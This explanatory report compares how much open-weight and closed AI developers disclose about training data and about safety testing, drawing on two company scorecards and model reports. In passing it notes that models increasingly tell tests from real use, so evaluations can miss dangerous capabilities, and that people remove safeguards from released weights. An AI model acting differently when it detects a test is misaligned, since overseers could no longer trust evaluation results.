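# Do open-weight AI developers disclose more about training data and less about safety testing than closed ones?

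## What openness and transparency mean, and which developers are compared

A large language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. Its developer trains it by running it on vast amounts of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished weights, so anyone can download the model and run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website, an app or a paid programming interface.

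Whether open-weight developers disclose more about their training data and less about their safety testing than closed developers depends on what "open" means and which companies are compared. People who follow the industry often say that both are true. Both claims are plausible, because a company that gives its model away seems to have little left to hide, while a company that sells a supervised service has customers and regulators asking whether it is safe.

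### What a downloader gets

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes weights as a space of numbers, learned from data, that maps a model's inputs to its outputs. To use them, a person also needs code that runs the model, a description of its architecture, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes all of these in its definition of open-weight, which a model meets only if an outsider can give it any input and compute the full set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. A user of a closed model usually sees only the text it returns.

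With that package, researchers can run any test they like, as often as they like, without asking the developer. They can inspect the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) and see how quickly its refusals disappear. But the weights don't include a list of the books, websites and conversations used to train the model. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite passages it has memorised, but these fall far short of a complete list. The weights also don't record which safety tests the developer ran before release, or what happened to users afterwards.

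*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares open weights to a finished artifact without its blueprint, and concludes that outsiders cannot verify safety claims unless they also have the training data and the post-training methods. This is slightly overstated, because outsiders can check some claims without either. If a developer claims that its model refuses nearly all of a set of harmful requests, anyone with the weights and the requests can test that. But if it claims to have filtered dangerous biology papers out of the training data, the weights offer only indirect evidence. The model may do badly on biology questions, but that could have other causes.

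The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven grades of access to AI models. In the first, no outsider can use the model. The next three are chat apps, programming interfaces, and interfaces that also let customers fine-tune the model. The fifth is downloadable weights, and the last two are weights together with training data and code, with or without limits on use. According to the report, people often call the first four grades "closed".

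Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current closed model. In Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), it had the highest score of any publicly available proprietary model on 3 December 2026. Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December, is a current open-weight model. Amazon calls it "a fully open-weights model", but that phrase covers only the weights. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with all three.

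"Open source" is a worse label than any of these because people use it for different things. Journalists and companies often apply it to any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for ordinary software, has also published a definition for AI, but papers describe it differently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says it keeps the comprehensive standards of traditional open source. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that it accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the data itself, and that this remains contested. A model could therefore meet the definition while its training data stayed private, so "fully open" is a better term for a model whose developer releases everything.

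### Weights, once released, stay released

A developer cannot recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but Bengio and colleagues explain that anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair those copies. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

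Developers can also build new models from released weights. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a report by Hugging Face, developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Any of these may inherit a flaw in the original. Some people also modify models specifically to remove the safeguards, which is much easier when they have the weights.

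Open-weight developers cannot take back a model once they release it, so only the tests they run beforehand can affect the decision to release. This makes the results of those tests more important to disclose than they would be for a service that the company can switch off. Bengio and colleagues argue that open-weight developers should run additional tests beyond those usual for closed models, because bad actors can retrain the model and remove its protections.

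Releasing a model's weights also changes what the developer can know about its use. Requests to a closed model pass through servers run by the provider or a partner, which can check them for misuse. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer doesn't see the requests. An open-weight developer might therefore publish few incident reports either because it is secretive or because it never learns of the incidents.

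### Openness and transparency

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from the team behind the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, distinguishes openness from transparency. A model is open if its weights are public, while a company is transparent if it tells the public significant things about its practices. Neither guarantees the other. A company can keep its weights private and publish a two-hundred-page account of how it tested the model, or release the weights with only a page of benchmark scores.

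Transparency about what, though? Four subjects matter here, and different people need each of them.

The first kind of disclosure concerns training data, including where the material came from, how the developer collected and filtered it, and on what legal terms. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company used their work, and private individuals want to know whether it used their personal information. Researchers need to know whether the questions in a test were already in the training data, because a model that has seen the answers will seem more capable than it is. However, *If open source is to win, it must go public* notes that unclear copyright status makes sharing data risky for developers. A frank list of sources could also help someone preparing a lawsuit.

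Safety evaluations are tests of harmful output, refusals, resistance to misuse, bias and privacy. Organizations that build on a model, such as hospitals and software firms, most need the results because the model's flaws carry over into their own systems.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are related but narrower. They test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by escaping human control. Governments and security teams need these results, and the stakes are high enough to treat them separately. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. There is a case for publishing such findings in less detail than others, since a full account of what the model got right might help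 an attacker.

The last subject is incidents, meaning harm, misuse, security breaches or unintended behaviour discovered outside normal testing. Victims and regulators need to know about them, as do rival developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

When developers disclose this information, most of it appears in a few types of document. A *model card* is a fairly short description of a model, its intended uses, its test scores and its limits. For an open-weight model, it is often the page where people download the weights. A *system card* tends to be longer and covers both the model and the safeguards around it, such as filters and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish system cards. A *technical report* is more like a research paper and focuses on architecture, training and performance. Companies use these labels loosely, so a document's title is a poor guide to how much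 safety testing it covers.

A *risk policy*, which many companies call a frontier safety framework, sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A policy can commit a company to testing for dangerous capabilities without reporting any test results. *Incident reports* have no settled form. One may be a company's blog post, a filing with a regulator or an account by the person harmed, so anyone counting incidents has to look in several places.

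### The developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading closed developers. The best-known open-weight developers are Chinese: Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). By March 2026 users had downloaded Qwen models almost a billion times, far more than any other open family. The main open-weight developers outside China are Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab, the French company Mistral and now Amazon.

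The capability gap between open-weight and proprietary models matters when comparing disclosure, because a weak model may have nothing dangerous to report. Raschka measures this gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on a common scale and looks back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different scale, the research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

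Other tests give longer lags. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the leading open-weight model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months for a newer model. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Amazon's launch figures show the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on the public coding test DeepSWE, but lost by 72.6 to 13.1 on Amazon's own unpublished set of very long tasks.

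Among released models, the strongest open-weight ones trail closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the test. That lag is short enough that if a dangerous-capability test was worth running on a closed model, it is probably also worth running on the open-weight model that roughly matches it months later. It is still reasonable to say that the many small open-weight models are too weak to be worth testing.

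Companies are hard to sort into open and closed because several release both kinds of model. Epoch AI's list of models, which records how the public can use each one, shows that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba do. Meta joined them in 2026. Epoch lists its Muse Spark, from April, as available only through a programming interface, while Amazon's comparison from December includes a model called Muse Spark Open among the open-weight models.

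| Company | A closed model | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Open |

Companies also change their release strategies. Baidu, another large Chinese technology company, pursued a closed strategy before it began releasing the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, handles the problem by classifying each release where it can and marking a family "mixed" where it cannot. This approach works for documents about a single model, such as a model card, but less well for a risk policy or an incident report, which may cover everything a company does.

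Studies that score whole companies therefore have to give each one a rough label. This report often refers to three groups: large open-weight developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta), leading closed developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), and enterprise developers, such as IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses. IBM and AI21 Labs also release weights, so an average over "open-weight developers" may combine a company that answers to corporate buyers with one that releases its models for anyone to use.

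### Three claims in one

In August 2026 the technology site The Next Web ran the headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That is a claim about how safe the models are. The claim about disclosure is a separate one, and it breaks into three parts that could each be true or false on its own:

1. Open-weight developers disclose more about training data than closed developers do.
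2. Open-weight developers disclose less about safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities.
3. How much a developer discloses on one subject predicts how much it discloses on another.

Parts 1 and 2 both compare groups, so "more" could mean either that a larger share of companies publish anything at all or that those that publish go into greater detail.

Part 3 is about individual companies, and the first two parts do not settle it. If both were true, comparing the two groups would show a trade-off, with the group that says more about data saying less about safety. Yet within each group, some companies might simply be more forthcoming than others, so that those with the best data documentation also had the best safety documentation. Both patterns can exist in the same set of companies, and which one shows up may depend on which companies are included.

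All three parts concern what developers publish, and a developer may run tests without publishing the results, for commercial or legal reasons or because the details are hazardous. It may also publish them late. British lawmakers criticized Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 model well before the model card and technical report. A survey taken in between would have found neither document, whatever tests Google had run by then. Public bodies also hold results back. AISI's first published analysis of how far open-weight models trail in cyber capability compared the new figure with a gap of six to ten months from earlier internal evaluations.

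Silence is still a problem for people who have to rely on the model, because they cannot tell whether the developer ran a test without publishing it or never ran it. Published results also call for caution. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so developers can miss a dangerous capability even when they test for it and report the results honestly.

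## How company scorecards rate open-weight and closed developers

Scorecards are the most direct way to compare what open-weight and closed developers disclose, because they apply the same questions to every company. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index) counts disclosures on many subjects, including training data and safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on safety and has no questions about training data.

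On average, open-weight developers score higher than closed ones on the Stanford index but far lower on the other scorecard. Much of this difference arises because the two scorecards rate different sets of companies.

### How the Stanford index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator it satisfies with public information about its flagship model. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and what the developer did about them. The other 36, called "downstream", cover how people use the model and how the company supervises that use.

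A company earns the point for licensed data only if it names its five largest sources. It earns the point for evaluating risks only if it tests the model before release and publishes the results when the model comes out. Some points are easier to earn. A developer that doesn't know how much energy its cloud provider used can earn the point for energy use by saying so and naming the provider. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without disclosing 100 facts about its model.

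The team contacted 23 companies in the spring of 2025. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists seven that wrote their own reports: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The team wrote reports for another six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, from public information. It also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant material that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on 4 to 16. A team member reviewed everything the agent retrieved.

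Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator, for a total of 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 89.4% of them and discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. The average company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on about 19 indicators and finished nearly 10 points higher, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Google finished on 41 and OpenAI on 35, but it would be unwise to read much into that six-point gap because it is smaller than the average gain during this process.

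The scorers also publish their reasons, which show how much a score can depend on wording. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek no point for disclosing how it acquired its data, although DeepSeek had said that it trained its base model on web pages and e-books. The scorers objected that it hadn't said whether the e-books came from an existing dataset or from its own crawling, and that it hadn't fully covered the later training that produced its R1 model. DeepSeek also gets no points for web crawling, as nobody had answered a question on GitHub about what its crawler was called.

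Meta earns the point for acquisition methods. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes a statement that Meta used publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, such as public Instagram and Facebook posts. The statement doesn't distinguish crawled pages from existing datasets, but the scorers took it to cover both. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Alibaba no point on the same indicator. Alibaba's technical report described 36 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in 119 languages, but those figures don't explain where Alibaba got the data.

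### Three editions

The average score rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives an average of 37 out of 100 for the 10 developers in the first edition, published in October 2023. The average was 58 for 14 developers in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as the most recent, so there are no scores for 2026 models.

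These averages measure slightly different things. In 2024 every company wrote its own report and could add facts it had never published, which accounted for much of the rise. For 2025 the team rewrote the test, leaving only nine indicators unchanged and adding 55 entirely new ones. Still, part of the fall reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

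Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 between 2024 and 2025, and it lost all 15 of its upstream points. Over the same period, its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. The drop would be better evidence that closing a model makes a company disclose less about how it built it if Mistral had not also stopped writing its own report. Meta's score also fell, from 60 to 31, although its flagship stayed open. Meta had been the most transparent company in 2023.

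### The average favours open-weight developers

Five of the 13 companies had an open-weight flagship model: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. The other eight were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. Wan and colleagues report that the open-weight group averaged higher overall and in all three domains (upstream, model and downstream), with the biggest lead upstream. The open-weight companies averaged 50 overall, compared with 35 for the closed ones.

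The paper gives two different totals for Meta (31 and 28) and for Anthropic (46 and 43), which affects those averages. The published mean of 40.69 works only if the totals are 31 and 46, and Meta's points in the detailed breakdown also add up to 31.

That breakdown gives each company's percentage in 15 groups of indicators, which cover 89 of the 100. It supports the open-weight lead in two of the three domains. Open-weight developers average 11.4 points out of 26 on the upstream indicators it includes, against 3.9 for closed developers, and 17.4 out of 30 on the model indicators, against 11.5. But closed developers are slightly ahead downstream, with 16.4 out of 33 against 15.8. The breakdown omits only three downstream indicators, and given the companies' totals, those three could hardly change the order. The downstream result is better described as a tie than as an open-weight win.

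These domains are too broad to test the popular claim, since "upstream" includes water use and "model" includes the terms of service. Four of the 15 groups come much closer to the subject:

- **Data acquisition** (12 indicators): where the data came from, including crawling, licences, users, paid workers and other AI models.
- **Data properties** (5): its size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider can see it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it.
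- **Risks** (5): which risks the developer considered, what its tests found, whether others can repeat them, and which outsiders took part.
- **Mitigations** (5): what the developer did to make the model safer, which risks each measure addresses, whether it worked, whether others can check, and how the company protects the weights from theft.

The group averages are easy to work out. On data acquisition, for example, IBM earned all 12 points, AI21 Labs 11, Meta 4, and Alibaba and DeepSeek 2 each. That makes 31 points out of a possible 60, or 52%. The same sum for each group gives these results:

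| Group of indicators | All 5 open-weight developers | All 8 closed developers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data acquisition | 52% | 18% |
| Data properties | 32% | 5% |
| Risks | 40% | 28% |
| Mitigations | 32% | 40% |

In this table, open-weight developers disclose far more about training data than closed ones, which supports half of the popular claim. But they also disclose more about risks and only slightly less about mitigations. This table alone would suggest that open-weight companies are more transparent, with one small exception.

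### IBM and AI21 Labs

The open-weight average of 50 is misleading because no developer in the group scored close to it. IBM's total score of 95 is the highest in the Index's history, AI21 Labs scored 66, and the other three scored between 26 and 32.

As enterprise developers, IBM and AI21 Labs have customers who may want to know what is in a model before building on it. They are also not the companies most people have in mind when they talk about open-weight AI. Wan and colleagues themselves describe Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as arguably the three most salient open-weight developers of 2025. Comparing those three with the leading closed developers changes the picture:

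| Group of indicators | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | IBM, AI21 Labs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data acquisition | 22% | 22% | 96% |
| Data properties | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Risks | 13% | 47% | 80% |
| Mitigations | 7% | 67% | 70% |

The large open-weight developers now trail the leading closed ones by a wide margin on both safety rows, and they no longer lead on where the data came from. Their average overall score is also now lower, at 30 compared with 41 for the closed developers.

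The result also holds when all eight closed developers are included, rather than only three. Removing just IBM and AI21 Labs lowers the open-weight score for risks from 40% to 13%, compared with 28% for the closed group. The open-weight score for mitigations falls from 32% to 7%, compared with 40%. Those two companies are therefore enough to explain why open-weight developers looked more forthcoming about risks. Removing IBM alone would also put the open-weight group behind on risks, since the other four developers average 25%.

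The choice of closed developers matters more for training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta keep a small lead over all eight closed developers on data acquisition, 22% to 18%. Writer, another enterprise developer, accounts for much of that 18%, and the other seven average 12% without it. If the enterprise developers (IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer) are left out, the popular claim that open-weight developers say more about data and less about safety holds on all four rows. It stops holding for data acquisition only when the comparison narrows to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because the closed companies that drop out, apart from Amazon, had disclosed nothing about it.

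### What the points consist of

The large open-weight developers and the closed developers tied exactly on data acquisition, with each group of three earning 8 of 36 points. In the open-weight group, Meta earned 4 points and Alibaba and DeepSeek earned 2 each. In the closed group, Google earned 4, Anthropic 3, and OpenAI 1. DeepSeek earned its points for describing its synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models for training. If the scorers had read DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books as generously as they read Meta's, the large open-weight group would have won by a point.

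The difference between 20% and 0% for data properties comes from a single indicator. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each stated how much data they had used, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not. None of the six earned a point for disclosing the mix of languages or subjects, for letting any outsider see the data, or for describing it well enough to replicate. Dataset size can help researchers estimate how a model was trained, but it wouldn't help an author find out whether a company had copied a book.

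The gap on risks is larger, but it doesn't fully match the split between open-weight and closed developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three points out of five. Google, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one, for listing the risks they had considered, and Alibaba earned none. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results on time. AI21 Labs and IBM have open-weight flagships, while Anthropic and OpenAI have closed ones. Google may be missing from this group because it published its Gemini 2.5 documents late, and the indicator requires results at release.

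Companies can also earn the same point on these indicators for very different tests. Wan and colleagues reproduce some of the results that earned IBM its point for risk evaluation. They are seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for a small Granite model, on categories such as violence, discrimination, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. This is a good safety evaluation, but it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, and the Index has no separate indicator for tests that do. IBM's 100% on risks therefore doesn't show that it disclosed more than Anthropic about severe risks.

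The gap is widest on mitigations, where the leading closed developers earned ten points and the large open-weight developers earned one. One of the five indicators seems unfair to the open-weight side because it covers how a company stops people from stealing or leaking its weights. A company that plans to publish its weights has less reason to discuss this, although IBM and AI21 Labs did earn the point. The paper's lists of companies make it possible to work out who else earned it and recalculate the row without that indicator. The leading closed developers then score 58% and the large open-weight ones 8%, so a wide gap remains. Mitigations was also the only row on which open-weight developers as a whole had trailed closed ones, and without the indicator the two groups are almost even, at 30% and 31%.

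Other indicators favour open-weight developers just as automatically. One awards a point for releasing the weights. Several concern the model's size and architecture, which are hard to keep secret once anyone can download it. Open-weight developers average 3.2 points out of 4 on the indicators for basic information about the model, while closed ones average 0.5. That gap and the point for releasing the weights account for nearly 4 of the 15 points by which open-weight developers lead overall. None of these indicators is in the four rows on data and safety, which is another reason to trust those rows more than the totals.

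### Old models, small groups

These scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025: Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. All four companies have released stronger models since, and some have changed how they release them. Dataset size was the one property that set the large open-weight developers apart in 2025, but in July 2026 Meta published a rough figure for a closed model, Muse Spark. Its training-data summary gives the size as more than 10 trillion tokens (Meta, 2026).

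The labels are also unreliable, because the Index classifies each company by its flagship model. Mistral counts as closed although it has released the weights of many models, and OpenAI counts as closed although it later released gpt-oss. Alibaba counts as open-weight although it also has closed models, such as the one Epoch AI describes in *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. Moving Mistral into the open-weight group would cut that group's lead on risks from 12 percentage points to 2. This only tests how much the label matters, since Mistral's scores would still describe Mistral Medium 3, a closed model.

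Many open-weight developers are missing from the Index. Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and the image-model company Stability AI did not reply to the team's invitation, and Nvidia and 01.AI declined. The Index also leaves out universities and non-profits, on the grounds that their practices naturally differ from those of companies. This makes sense for an index of companies, but it excludes fully open public projects such as Apertus. Including such projects would probably raise open-weight developers' average on data a lot, but that average would be even less informative about Alibaba or DeepSeek.

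The groups are also small. With three companies and five indicators, a single point moves the average by almost 7 percentage points, so the 13% and 47% for risks represent two points and seven. The gap on mitigations, one point against ten, could remain after several changed scoring decisions, and the gap on risks after a couple, but a single change would break the tie on data acquisition. These 13 companies are not a random sample, so a significance test would not show how the next open-weight developer will behave.

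Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't, but this doesn't explain the safety gap between the large developers. Meta wrote its own report and earned one point on risks and none on mitigations, while Anthropic didn't write its own and earned three points on risks and four on mitigations.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent. It came out in July and used evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies, all of which except Z.ai are also in the Stanford index.

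The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and its choice of indicators reflects this. A company can gain credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and for filling in the institute's own survey. Institute staff collected the evidence, but seven outside experts graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on extinction risk from AI.

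There are 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The experts read the evidence on each company and gave the company a letter grade in each domain within their field. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged their grades to get domain scores, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score. It used the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. It keeps the individual grades confidential. Anyone who doubts a score in the Stanford index can look up the indicator and the reason for the score. The institute's evidence is public, but the experts used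 their own judgement to turn it into grades.

The bigger difference is that these grades cover conduct as well as disclosure. The current-harms domain includes how models perform on safety benchmarks, whether chatbots have allegedly harmed people, and whether a company works with the military. Anthropic was criticised for its military work, and xAI for reports that its Grok model had produced sexualised images of minors. A company could disclose all of this and still get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute also says it has trouble distinguishing companies with poor safety practices from those that say little about their practices.

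The comparison below groups the companies by how they mainly release their models. Meta has its own category because by June 2026 it had both open-weight and closed models.

| Company | Main release strategy | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
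| xAI | Closed | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| Meta | Both | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Open-weight | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The four closed developers average 1.90 and the four open-weight ones 0.64. Putting Meta in either group makes little difference. All four open-weight developers failed on risk assessment, and no closed developer did. According to the institute, most of the companies at the bottom of that domain offered "little to no substance to assess". That phrase is better evidence about disclosure than the grade, because it means the graders had almost nothing to read. The companies may still have run the tests.

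The gap between closed and large open-weight developers varies by domain. When the letter grades are converted back into points, the three leading closed developers average 2.3 for risk assessment, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average 0.4. The gap is the same size for information sharing, 2.9 against 1.0, but smaller for current harms, 2.2 against 1.0, where Alibaba and Z.ai are only one step below OpenAI and Google. For current harms, the graders could rely most on outside evidence, such as benchmark results, instead of company documents. One reviewer found Alibaba's benchmark performance stronger than expected. The wider gaps in the domains that depend more on company documents suggest that at least part of the large open-weight developers' low overall score reflects how much they disclose. This reading is uncertain, because lawsuits and news reports over alleged harms also lowered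 OpenAI's and Google's grades for current harms.

DeepSeek's results show the same difference. Among the eight companies that both indexes cover, it ranks fourth on Stanford's and seventh on the AI Safety Index. Much of its Stanford score came from describing its architecture and computing hardware, neither of which counts toward the AI Safety Index. So a company can be fairly open about its engineering and still publish very little that a safety reviewer can use.

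### Fourth place and three failures

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and from a D to a D+, between the winter 2025 edition and the summer one. The institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework, more internal and external evaluations, and rewards for people who report flaws that could lead to catastrophe. During the same months, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. The institute doesn't attribute Meta's improvement to the closed release, and a safety framework applies to a whole company whether or not it releases its weights. Still, Meta's D+ for risk assessment is hard to use as evidence about open-weight developers, because the grade may partly reflect work on a closed model.

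Three companies received an F overall: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute stresses that they come from three different continents. Their release strategies also differ. DeepSeek publishes its weights, Mistral releases both open-weight and closed models, and xAI's Grok 3 was a closed model in the Stanford index. Mistral came last, with an F in every domain except information sharing. Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek had published a safety framework.

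xAI, by contrast, had a framework and had published some dangerous-capability results, which probably earned it a D- for risk assessment. But one reviewer found "gaping holes" in those results, including no data on whether its model could carry out AI research. Its overall score is below those of Z.ai and Alibaba, both of which publish weights. Keeping a model closed evidently doesn't make a company forthcoming about safety, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for the high average among closed developers.

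Those three, along with Meta and Z.ai, were also the only companies to answer the institute's survey, and these five took the top five places. Their ranking may partly reflect their willingness to cooperate with the institute, because their survey answers gave the graders information that the other four companies had not volunteered.

The most important difference between the AI Safety Index and the Stanford index is which companies they cover. The institute chose developers with highly capable models, plus at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer are not among them, so the AI Safety Index never includes the two open-weight companies that did best on risks in the Stanford index. Its results support the narrower finding about Alibaba and DeepSeek, a year later and with different graders, but they are not independent proof that open-weight developers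 in general disclose less about safety.

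## What developers publish about training data

In the 2025 Stanford index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did no better than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at explaining where their training data came from. Most of the documents that open-weight developers have published since then give the amount of data and describe how the developer cleaned it, but they rarely name its sources. Fuller disclosures come mainly from universities, non-profits, public projects and a few companies such as Nvidia and IBM.

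### A ladder of data disclosure

A developer can disclose its training data at several levels of detail:

1. nothing at all
2. a token count
3. broad categories, such as web pages, code and books
4. named sources, with the share of the data that came from each
5. filtering methods, meaning how the developer removed duplicates, spam, personal information or test questions
6. the data itself, available to download

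Developers don't always follow this order, and several explain their filters at length without naming a source. At every step below the last, readers also have to take the developer's description on trust. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) puts all such descriptions in a single level of transparency, whether they cover sources, synthetic data, consent or contracts with data providers.

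Token counts are an imprecise measure of how much text a model was trained on, because companies split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model trained partly for Korean, gives a count of 12.5 trillion tokens using the model's own tokenizer. The same text comes to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried. Two companies could therefore train on identical text and publish token counts 20% apart.

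The token count may also include repeated data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a code dataset of 428 billion tokens that the developers used three times, so it supplied 1.28 trillion tokens, or 5.6% of the total. Readers know this only because the report names its sources and gives the size, number of repeats and share of each.

### Open-weight models: plenty about filters, little about sources

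Moonshot is among the developers that disclose the least about training data. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives a total of 15.5 trillion tokens. The model card for the newer Kimi K3, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, has dozens of benchmark scores but no section on training data. Nvidia's own card for the same model lists the amount of text, the amount of image data and the method of collection as "Undisclosed". Moonshot's card links to a longer report, so the company may have published more than people see on the page where they download the model.

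DeepSeek publishes more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) gives a total of 45 trillion tokens, seven eighths of them from text-only material and the rest from material combining text and images. DeepSeek found that its web crawler favoured pages that were mostly text, so it restarted the crawler from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed images that had little to do with their captions. It also removed poor machine translations and text written by weaker AI models, on the grounds that these mostly repeat what the data already contains. Engineers could learn a lot from this account, but it doesn't break down the text-only data by source or subject.

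Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) also gives more detail about how training data was prepared than about where it came from. It describes a classifier, trained partly on Wikipedia entries, that finds rare facts in otherwise mediocre web pages. It reports that new material increased the amount of unique code by 28%. For maths and science, it mentions web pages, books and papers but doesn't identify the books.

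Alibaba discloses about the same level of detail for Qwen3. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) summarises Qwen3's training data as three stages: general text, then science and code, then long documents. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) gives more detail on filtering, naming the software that extracted text from web pages and the framework that cleaned it. It divides the sources of its 20.7 trillion tokens into only four types: web crawls, code repositories, PDFs and synthetic data.

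The term "synthetic" can be misleading. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, of which about 6.5 trillion were web text rephrased by AI. A reader who sees only the word "synthetic" might not realize that people wrote the original text.

### Nvidia, IBM and the fully open projects

Nvidia is the clearest exception among large companies that release weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) divides 20 trillion tokens into 19 categories and charts the share of each in two phases of training. Filtered and synthetic web pages make up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second. The report names many sources, including Reddit datasets, California's state regulations and a collection of Canadian court decisions. It also names the Qwen models that Nvidia used to write or clean much of the new synthetic data.

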